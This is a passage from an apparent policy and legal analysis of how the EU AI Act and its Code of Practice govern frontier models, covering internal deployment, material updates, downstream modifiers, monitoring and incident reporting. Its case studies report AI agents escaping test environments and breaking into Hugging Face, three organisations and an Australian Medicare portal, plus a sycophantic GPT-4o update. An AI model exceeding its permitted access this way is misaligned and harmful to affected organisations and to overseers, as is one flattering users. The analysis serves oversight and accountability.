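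It is hard to find a basis for this position in the Act. As Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out, the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as the trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which does not describe an accident during a laboratory test. The position would also delay the duty to assess a model's risks until the model has already got out, which is too late for the assessment to prevent anything.

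The readings lead to different results for models that a company sells and models that it keeps.

| Reading | Model that the company later releases | Model that the company never releases |
|---|---|---|
| Duties start at release | No duties during development | No duties |
| Release brings in the whole lifecycle | Duties during development, which the AI Office can enforce only after release | No duties |
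| Internal deployment can count as release | Duties from the first internal deployment in the EU, unless solely for scientific research | The same |
| Effects on the EU market bring in the Act | Duties before release only if the model affects the EU market | Duties only if the model affects the EU market |

For models that reach the market, the second reading has the best support because it gives meaning to both the research exclusion and the references to the entire lifecycle. For models that stay inside the company, the text better supports the companies' position. The broad reading is possible, but a court would have to accept that a company can supply a product to itself, and the omission in Article 2(1)(a) is a strong reason to reject that idea.

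The guidelines treat all versions from one large pre-training run as the same model. A company that already sells one version can therefore hardly claim that its work on a later, unreleased version is research before the model is placed on the market. Whether the duties apply to an internal model could thus depend on which pre-training run it came from. Companies that build several generations of products on one run would have the least room to rely on the research exclusion.

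### The internal model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described problems with a model trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods. After OpenAI made the model available for limited internal use, staff observed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. It then restored limited access.

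OpenAI had therefore tested the model before its staff used it, but had tested for the wrong things. Its explanation is that persistence gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted, so a useful evaluation needs tasks about as long as those in real use. If a model takes an unwanted action once in every 1,000 steps on average, with each step independent of the others, a 20-step test has a 2% chance of showing the problem and a 2,000-step task has an 86% chance. A company could run dozens of short tests without seeing the problem, then encounter it in the first few days of use.

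None of the Code's fixed triggers would have required a full assessment before OpenAI gave its staff access, because the model was not going on the market. If OpenAI had chosen user access as a trigger point, it would have had to run a light test. Measure 4.2 required OpenAI to decide, before anyone used the model, that the systemic risks were acceptable. It is unclear from the public account whether OpenAI made that decision in the form the Code sets out, but it had run evaluations that could have supported one.

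The Code is also vague about what a company should do when employees notice failures in an unreleased model. These failures come from neither light tests nor monitoring after release, so the Code does not tie a deeper assessment to them unless they are serious enough to count as incidents. A near miss can be a reason to reassess the Framework, but that reassessment reviews the company's procedures and need not include new tests of the model.

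OpenAI went further than this minimum. It stopped the use, looked for the cause, added safeguards and tested again, which is close to the cycle the Code prescribes when risks are unacceptable. It attributed the decision to its own experience with gradual deployment. Of the three cases, this one best supports the companies' argument that they can manage internal risks without a legal duty, although outsiders know about it only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

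### The tests that reached other organisations

The other incidents happened while companies were testing what their models could do. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws when agents running on them attacked Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx dates the start of the attack to an evaluation on 9 July, but OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* (2026), published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, the date of its post about the internal model, OpenAI established that its agents had probably carried out the attack. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it.

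*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes an agent powered by two OpenAI models. Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies assume that OpenAI was testing before a market launch. Their objection would fail for either model if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU, or had sold an earlier version from the same pre-training run.

The attack happened while OpenAI was still assessing the models' cyber skills. No fixed trigger in the Code would have required a full assessment first, and adding one would make little sense, because tests like this are part of a full assessment. The Code uses evaluations to discover risk, and its triggers do not cover an evaluation that is itself dangerous. A signatory could still apply Measure 4.2 to the test by deciding, before starting, whether the risk would be acceptable if the model turned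 out to be much more capable than expected. It could then choose containment strong enough for that case.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had found the cases by reviewing more than 140,000 evaluation runs, apparently in response to the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reported that the tests dated back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest of these tests.

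The three models had reached different stages by the time of the disclosure:

- Opus 4.7 was on general release. The Code required a full assessment before that release, and the research exclusion can't cover any test that took place after it.
- Mythos 5 was available only to selected users. Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's testing, for Mythos 5 and the public model Fable 5 on 9 June. The Code required a full assessment of both if Fable 5 was on sale in the EU.
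- The internal model had no release date that could have triggered a full assessment, so only Measure 4.2 and any trigger points that Anthropic had chosen applied to it.

The late discovery is a bigger problem for the assessments than the missing trigger. If Anthropic first learned of the breaches from its review, anything it told the AI Office about these models before then left out the clearest evidence of what the models could do. A stricter schedule of tests would not have helped, because the tests had already produced the evidence and nobody had recognised it. A rule that someone must check the logs of each cyber test before the company relies on its results might have caught the breaches earlier.

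KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* adds that the Anthropic tests involved an outside testing partner, Irregular. This probably does not reduce Anthropic's responsibility, since the guidelines count development work that others do on a provider's behalf as part of the model's lifecycle. The company's risk controls therefore have to cover its contractors' test environments.

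### How the Commission has responded

Commission officials said on 31 July that the two companies had told the Commission about both sets of incidents before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A day earlier, Soares had quoted the Digital SME Alliance, a European industry group, complaining that Europe's response had been "silence". The Commission could do little more than talk until its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

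AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI companies and that the requests also covered copyright. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the Act's scientific panel that the safety questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI and Anthropic. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. According to Constantin's summary of that report, the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient.

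On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said that companies do report incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Much of the Code depends on notification by the provider, which can't work in those cases.

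KultureGeek reported that the replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not publicly found that Anthropic or OpenAI broke the rules.

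Bloomberg's sources also described a possible legal basis. They said the Act exempts research, but the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This goes further than the official's position in October, because there could be such a failure only if the duty to assess already applied during the research. It would not be enough to argue that the Act began to apply when the agents got out. Under the second reading, the duty does apply during research for any model that later reached the market. For a model that never did, the Commission would still need either the broad reading or the argument from effects.

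The argument from effects also depends on facts that were still missing in December. Hugging Face is an American platform. Bloomberg reported that the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. The official had already cited Hugging Face as a case with an impact on the EU market, presumably because European developers use it. A court might want evidence that the attack disrupted their work or exposed their data.

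OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that a fine for the attack on Hugging Face or Anthropic's disclosure would be retroactive, because both came before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. These can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to KultureGeek, the Commission has asked how the two companies have changed their risk assessments since the incidents. An inadequate answer would be easier to penalise, because it would concern what they did after 2 August.

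## Which changes to a released model require a new full assessment?

Once a model is on the market, a signatory must assess it in full again when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. On these grounds, Measure 7.6 of the Code ("Model Report updates") requires the signatory to update its report, and Measure 1.2 requires it to repeat the full four-step assessment. Samwald and colleagues require that the case be "materially undermined" and give five examples of what could undermine it.

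### The five examples

The first example refers back to the Model Report, where the company lists conditions that would undermine its reasons. If one of these conditions comes true, the company has grounds for a new assessment. For instance, it might have written that its case depends on the model failing most attempts at a simulated network attack, or on a filter that blocks nearly all requests for help with pathogens. If tests or attackers then showed otherwise, it could hardly deny the need to act. But the company chooses how specific to be, and a condition such as "a substantial increase in capability" adds nothing to the general rule. The AI Office receives every signatory's list and can compare them.

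The second example is a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute. Of these, only post-training changes the model's weights, so a product team may add a tool or raise the limit on inference compute without involving the people who tested the model. The example covers changes that "will" happen, so a planned upgrade counts before it goes live.

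The third example is a material change in how people use the model or build it into AI systems. Customers make many of these changes. An electricity company might connect the model to software that controls its network, and the developer might not find out for months.

The fourth example is a serious incident or near miss, which can involve a similar model instead of the signatory's own. Samwald and colleagues define a similar model as one that the signatory assumes, based on the information it has, to closely match its own in capabilities, tendencies and affordances. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could therefore have been a reason for a competitor with a similar model to reopen its assessment, even if that model had never done anything like it.

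The fifth example can apply even if the model has not changed. New evidence may show that the original tests did not reliably predict behaviour outside the test environment, or testing methods may improve substantially. For example, if Anthropic did not know about the breaches involving Opus 4.7 when it assessed that model, its July 2026 review of old test runs gave it strong grounds to doubt the assessment.

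### Who judges what is material

The company first judges whether a change requires a new full assessment, and the AI Office can disagree later. The standard is "reasonable grounds to believe", which most naturally means what a careful company would conclude from the evidence. A company could not defend itself just by saying that none of its staff were worried.

The Code's glossary does not define "material". The European Commission has a study of Commitment 8, but there seems to be no similar study of Commitment 7, which contains the update rule. According to the Commission, the AI Office may issue guidance to clarify the Code's concepts. The AI Office also chairs the signatories' taskforce, which the Commission describes as a way to help ensure the Code is applied coherently. A shared definition of "material" would fit that purpose well.

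Until then, the best test comes from the wording of the rule, which requires that the change undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risks. The size of the change therefore matters less than its effect on those reasons. A small improvement in planning laboratory work could undermine the case on biological weapons if the model was already just below a risk tier, while a large improvement in translation probably would not.

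The safety margin helps to measure whether a change is material. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, so the company has already accounted for any gain within it. A gain that uses up the margin is material, whatever the company calls the update.

This test only works if the company compares each update with the version it last assessed in full. Suppose it accepted a model that succeeded in 20% of attempts at a hacking test, set its risk tier at 50%, and decided to act at 35%. If each monthly update adds five percentage points, no update looks important compared with the previous version. But the third update is 15 points above the assessed version and reaches the 35% at which the company decided to act. The Code supports this comparison because the rule is about the justification in the Model Report, which describes the assessed version.

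To show that an update is immaterial, a company could apply the Code's test for "similarly safe or safer" models, which otherwise serves mainly to excuse companies from using outside evaluators. If the new version passes with the old one as its reference model, the earlier case for the model's safety probably still holds. However, the Code does not formally exempt such updates from Measure 7.6, and the result is only as reliable as the company's knowledge of what has changed.

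A company might also argue that an update adds little risk because a rival already sells something equally dangerous. A related argument underlies clauses that let a company advance its models' capabilities because competitors have released potentially unsafe systems. According to CADE, the AI Office said at the July 2026 taskforce meeting that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

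### Measuring how much a model has changed

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, addresses the closely related question of when a modified model has changed so much that regulators should treat it as a new one. It concludes that there is no objective dividing line. It describes two ways to measure the change and leaves the thresholds to policymakers.

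The first way is to test both versions and compare either their scores across a range of abilities or their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that don't show up in the scores. If two versions each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, they may have failed on the same 200 questions or on entirely different ones, in which case one version is right and the other wrong on 400 questions.

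The other way is to use proxies such as the fine-tuning method, the compute or the amount of data. Proxies are usually faster and cheaper, but Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend experiments to check how well they predict changes in behaviour. A developer needs to know what it trained the model on as well as how much, because a short round of training on dangerous material could matter more than a long one on grammar.

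Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider whether a provider could assess future changes in advance. The AI Act allows something like this for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software. A change to such a system counts as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee it in its original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so the definition does not directly apply to them. In theory, a provider could establish a limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, then plan for the worst case. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for establishing such a limit and doubt that one will appear soon.

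Companies can more realistically plan ahead for tools and inference compute. They can test a model with a browser, or with ten times the normal limit on inference compute, before offering either to customers. Under the Code's recitals, signatories should consider the software and computing resources that a model may foreseeably use. If the first full assessment covered the browser, adding it a month later would not undermine the case. A company that assessed the model only as a plain chatbot would have to assess it with the browser later.

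Some companies must follow both sets of rules because they sell both a model and products built on it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that a system can move into a higher risk class when someone applies it in a new area, and that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems is harder to define. A new tool that reopens a company's model assessment under the Code could therefore also raise separate questions about the product under the Act.

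### Deliberate changes and discovered ones

Under the second paragraph of Measure 7.6, if a deliberate change to a model triggers an update of the Model Report, the company must finish the update and the underlying full assessment before it makes the change available on the market. If anything else triggers an update, the company "should" finish it within a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it.

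The Code does not specify how long a reasonable time is, although it sets deadlines in days for reporting serious incidents. Its example of 20 business days for an evaluation gives some guidance. A company that learned of a new way to get past its model's safeguards might need a few days to reproduce the problem, four weeks to test the model properly and another week or two to write up the results. It could easily defend taking two months but would struggle to defend six, particularly as it may reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply.

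A company has a reasonable time to complete the assessment and the report, but less room to delay its response to the danger. Under Measure 4.2, it may keep a model on the market only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Once it has good reason to doubt that determination, the safest course is to restrict the model or strengthen its safeguards before finishing the assessment. The Code does not expressly require this order, and a company could argue that its old determination stands until a new assessment replaces it. That argument is weak when the new evidence concerns a severe risk, because Measure 4.2 also applies when a company can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable.

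A signatory must complete its assessment before a deliberate change goes live, but the AI Office may receive the evidence after customers have started using the changed model. The signatory must send an updated Model Report within five business days of confirming the update. The 15-day extension for first reports also applies to updates, on the same conditions. If a signatory can add the extension to the normal five days, the Office could wait four weeks for the full report.

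A company can also change a model deliberately without foreseeing the effect. It may train the model further to make it better at programming, conclude that the update is too small to matter, and release it without a full assessment. If it later finds that the model has also become much better at hacking, it has only the looser duty that applies to discoveries. A company therefore gains time by underestimating its updates, whether intentionally or not.

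The Code limits this problem in two ways. The company has to consider whether it had reasonable grounds before the release, and light tests at well-chosen trigger points would produce some of the evidence. If a light test before an update showed a sharp rise in the score, the company could not treat the change as a later discovery. But if it ran only weak tests, or none at that point, there might be little evidence to contradict that claim. A trigger point before every update that reaches customers would solve much of this problem, and the AI Office could reasonably ask any signatory without one to explain why.

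### Several releases can be one model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run counts as the same model, which makes Measure 7.6 more important than it first appears.

Under the final guidelines, a provider's own modifications never create a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, shows that the earlier working paper would have allowed such modifications, including fine-tuning, to do so.

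As a result, a company might count as placing a model on the market only once, even if it launches several products from it. Suppose a company releases versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 from one pre-training run. Version 5 needs a full assessment before release regardless. The company can describe 5.1 and 5.2 as changes to a model already on the market, in which case they need a full assessment before release only if the changes are material.

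A company must assess a model before its first release even if it expects no problems, but before a later release only if it has grounds to believe that something has changed. A large improvement still requires an assessment before release. For example, if version 5.1 can complete cyber-attacks that version 5 could not, the change is material. If a new version shows only modest gains on public benchmarks, the company could release it after a light test and might not assess it thoroughly until the fixed six-month update.

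The Commission's broad concept of a model probably applies, although the Code's definition can support a stricter reading. Under that definition, references to the model mean the relevant versions "as the context requires", and one could argue that the context of the rule on assessment before release requires a full assessment of each major version. The Code's recitals support this argument because they favour interpretations that serve the assessment of systemic risk. But they also require signatories to read the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance, and the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's. The Commission's concept widens what each assessment has to cover, but it also means that fewer releases count as first releases.

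The guidelines are unclear on whether a distilled model, which is a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one, is a version of the larger model or a separate model. It could count as later development of the larger model, in which case it belongs in that model's assessment. But when a provider counts the compute behind a distilled model, it need not include the compute that trained the larger one. A company could therefore present the distilled model as a separate product far below the 10^25 threshold, even if it had inherited many of the larger model's abilities.

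Outsiders usually can't tell which rule a release falls under, because companies rarely publish which pre-training run a model comes from. The AI Office can find out from the Model Report.

### When another company modifies the model

When a company modifies a model that somebody else developed, the European Commission treats this company, a downstream modifier, as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

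If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55, including risk assessment. A modifier that has signed the Code must complete a full assessment before first releasing the modified model in the EU.

The same further training can therefore have different consequences depending on who does it. If the original developer trains its model further, using half as much compute as it used for the original training, the result still counts as the same model and needs a new assessment only if the change is material. If another company downloads the weights and does the same training, it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must do a full assessment of its own. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large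 modification by another company will change the risks.

If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute trained a model with systemic risk, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the general threshold of 10^25 operations, instead of a third of the original model's compute. The table compares the two limits in floating-point operations.

| Compute that trained the original | Limit if the modifier knows this figure | Limit if it cannot know or estimate it |
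|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

A modifier that knows the figure for the largest model in the table can use 50 times as much compute before the duties apply as one that doesn't. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask the original developer for the figure, which the developer has little reason to share.

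The Commission defends a relative threshold by arguing that training a larger model on the same data takes proportionally more compute, so a fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

The main objection to the one-third compute threshold is that compute measures effort better than danger. Removing a model's safeguards may take very little training, because the model already has the knowledge and the modifier only needs to change which requests it refuses. Pacchiardi and colleagues list compute, the type of alteration and the data as possible proxies, and they want evidence linking any such measure to behaviour. The Commission's rule is easier to apply, since a small firm can check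 it without testing the model. However, the Commission presents the threshold as an indication, so it could treat a much smaller modification as significant if the capabilities or risks had clearly changed.

Below the threshold, the original provider keeps much of the responsibility. The Code requires safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the company distributes the model. If a signatory learns that customers are widely using a modified version with its safeguards removed, that change in use can be grounds for a new assessment. Orrick expects original providers to consider licence terms that require modifiers to share performance information. Such terms would help a provider notice changes, but they are hard to enforce once anyone can download the weights.

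The Commission also names control of the weights as an important factor in deciding whether a modification is the original provider's or someone else's, and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. When a customer uploads data and the provider's servers train a customised version, the provider still holds the weights. The provider may then have to treat the result as its own development of the same model, and consider whether thousands of small customisations together change the risk.

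### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

An OpenAI update on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the effect, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI published a review of the episode on 2 May. Before the release, it had run its usual automated evaluations and safety tests and tried the update on a small number of users. The evaluation results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

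The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed these changes had together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

Classifying the update under the Code, which was published in July 2025, first requires deciding whether sycophancy creates a systemic risk. The Code's listed risk of harmful manipulation concerns the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. Sycophancy does not fit this well, because a model that tells everyone what they want to hear has no particular aim. But signatories must also look for other risks, and the examples they must consider include risks to public mental health. ChatGPT's very large number of users would also count towards treating sycophancy as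 a systemic risk. However, a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and weaker models flatter people too. A company could reach either conclusion in good faith.

If sycophancy did count, the update would involve both a deliberate change through post-training and a changed tendency, which appear in the Code's second example. But OpenAI would have needed to complete a full assessment beforehand only if it had reasonable grounds to expect a material change. The good test results and OpenAI's expectation of a subtle update were evidence against such a change, while the testers' unease and the untried combination of reward signals were evidence for one. OpenAI could probably have released the update after a light test without clearly breaking the rule.

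After the release, the looser deadline for discoveries would have applied. OpenAI removed the immediate problem by restoring the old version, which took far less time than a full assessment reasonably would. Under the fifth example, OpenAI would still have had reason to update its Model Report, even though it had already made the case for accepting the old version's risks. The episode had exposed a kind of behaviour that its evaluations did not cover, so any later update could have caused the same failure without the tests detecting it.

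Directly comparing answers from the two versions might have caught the problem sooner. The new version's general scores looked good, but it responded differently in ordinary conversations. OpenAI still had the previous version and could have sent the same emotional or opinionated messages to both. After the episode, it undertook to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the scores looked good. This commitment is stricter than Measure 7.6, under which a company must first connect the behaviour to a systemic risk.

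If OpenAI had made the same mistake with GPT-4o in October 2025, the new rules might still not have applied to the model in full. GPT-4o had been on the market since May 2024, so its deadline was August 2027. The European Commission's guidelines state that this longer deadline covers older models throughout their lifecycle. A provider's later updates are part of that lifecycle, so they appear to share the deadline. The guidelines therefore give more support than the Act's wording alone to the argument that older models keep the longer deadline after an upgrade.

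## What do monitoring, incident reports and the six-month update add?

After releasing a model, a company needs to notice anything that undermines its case for accepting the risks, and much of that evidence will come from outside its own tests. Signatories of the Code therefore monitor a model from the day they place it on the market until they withdraw it (Measure 3.5). They report serious incidents to the AI Office within days (Commitment 9) and reassess their most capable models every six months, even if they have noticed no such evidence (Measure 7.6).

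### Monitoring after release

According to Samwald and colleagues, the main purposes of post-market monitoring are to show whether a systemic risk might no longer be acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Signatories also promise to use their "best efforts" to collect information that helps them forecast when they will reach the next risk tier.

Companies have to gather information about a model's capabilities, tendencies, affordances and effects. Tests before release reveal the least about effects. They can show that a model writes persuasive messages, but only monitoring can show whether somebody is sending those messages to millions of voters.

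The measure lists eleven example methods. Some gather reports from other people through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms or bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). In others, the company searches known malware, software repositories and public forums for traces of its model, or analyses usage logs in ways that protect privacy. It may also monitor things that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Signatories must take these examples into account but don't have to use any particular one.

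A signatory that sells a system built on its own model must monitor the model inside that system, but it has no matching duty to monitor products that its customers build. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed limiting monitoring inside systems more generally. It argued that such monitoring can raise serious privacy problems and conflict with the requirements of heavily regulated customers, and that providers should only have to investigate reports from the companies that build and run the systems. The final Code comes close to this for customers' products, so a provider may learn of a dangerous use only if a customer notices and reports it.

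*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, found that outsiders can see little of how providers monitor, escalate and respond to emerging findings on biological risk. It recommends set processes for all three, and a specified response for each capability threshold. Without such processes, an analyst who finds worrying questions about pathogens in the logs may not know whom to tell or how quickly. The Code requires companies to assign responsibility for managing risk, but it sets no deadline for passing a finding from the monitoring team to the people who decide whether to reassess the model.

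GovAI also found that evaluations have covered trusted access programmes less consistently. These programmes give selected users access on different terms from the general public. Monitoring matters more if these users have fewer safeguards, because there is less to stop a request that the company did not foresee.

### Access for outside evaluators

Signatories must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, unless it counts as similarly safe or safer than an accepted reference model. For each systemic risk, this covers:

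- the most capable version on the market;
- that version's chains of thought, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that its developer has not trained to refuse requests.

Access to the version with the fewest safeguards is the riskiest, so a signatory may admit fewer evaluators to that version and apply stricter security. It can provide access through an API, on its own premises or on hardware it supplies. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, but the Code does not specify how many are adequate.

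The second draft would have given outside evaluators time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. The submission in the lobby register opposed this and favoured a variety of approaches, including bug bounties and independent research. The final text keeps free access after release, but its detailed provisions on time, staff and engineering support apply to the evaluations in a full assessment.

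Evaluators also receive some protection. A company must not train its models on their tests without permission, or retaliate against them for testing or publishing, as long as they meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Its disclosure policy must not delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. If evaluators break a safeguard, the company may therefore have grounds for a new assessment six weeks before the public hears about it.

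### Which incidents companies must report

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome, and the law firm Latham & Watkins lists four: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; and serious harm to property or the environment.

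The Code turns "without undue delay" into numbers of days, which run from the moment the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
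| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

These are probably calendar days, since the same chapter uses "business days" elsewhere. The deadline applies even if the company suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model contributed directly or indirectly. Only exceptional circumstances excuse a late report.

The initial report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. While the incident remains unresolved, the company sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must include a root cause analysis and any related patterns found in monitoring. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures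 to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for this, so the AI Office could wait many months for a complete explanation.

The European Commission published a template for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares this reporting to notifying data breaches under EU privacy law, because a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm would expect the template to have a clear field showing whether a report is the first, an intermediate one or the last.

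The larger problem is deciding which incidents count as serious. The Code sets a reporting deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but they are not among the Act's four outcomes. If an agent breaks into a server, reads some files and leaves, it may not have caused any of the four. A signatory could then argue that the Act required no report, even though the signatory had promised in the Code to report serious breaches. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), its draft guidance on incident reporting, covers high-risk AI systems but not the reporting duty of model providers.

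Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI reported the attack within the five-day limit. It established on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and a Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the Commission (Swissinfo, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*).

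OpenAI did not file a formal report on another case. In September, independent security researchers described how OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* (2026) reported that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company, and suggested that OpenAI might be reading the reporting duty narrowly. That is plausible, but if OpenAI's account is right, there may have been nothing serious to report.

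If the researchers are right and the attempts failed, the case looks more like a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. None of the four deadlines applies to a near miss. The AI Office would usually learn of one only as part of a pattern in a report on a later incident, or through an updated Model Report.

After a serious incident or near miss, a company must reopen the full assessment only if the event materially undermines its case for accepting the risks. If the company had assumed that its model could not get out of a test environment, one escape would be enough. If it had expected occasional failures and prepared for them, its case might still hold. Either way, the company must take the incident into account in its safeguards.

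### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from emails and text messages that the government later released. The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had been assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency, then turned to the Medicare statistics website.

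The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it emailed an address for reporting security flaws at Services Australia, the responsible agency. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed that the company took so long to notify the government. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia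 Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), he dated the access to 18 June, which was still the date in California.

EU law did not govern this breach of an Australian government server, so the EU deadlines are only a point of comparison. The breach went unrecorded for up to 54 days, and at least another 29 passed before OpenAI sent its email. The 54 days would not have counted under the Code, because its deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. If OpenAI became aware on 12 August and the breach was serious, the initial report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before the email. Even the longest deadline, 15 days, would have expired on 27 August. The first intermediate report could have been due on 14 September, four days after Australia first heard of the breach.

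Reporting this breach would be the safer choice, particularly as the initial report may leave gaps to fill in later. The agent ran instructions on a government server without permission, and an attacker who found the same flaw could have done more. A company could still argue that the breach was not serious enough to trigger any reporting deadline, since the agent apparently took no personal data and did no lasting damage.

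The Code also sets no deadline for telling the victim. Its reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, so a company could meet every deadline while the affected organisation still had an unfixed vulnerability. OpenAI's email at least offered Services Australia a briefing and evidence that could help it fix the vulnerability, which the agency confirmed on 15 September.

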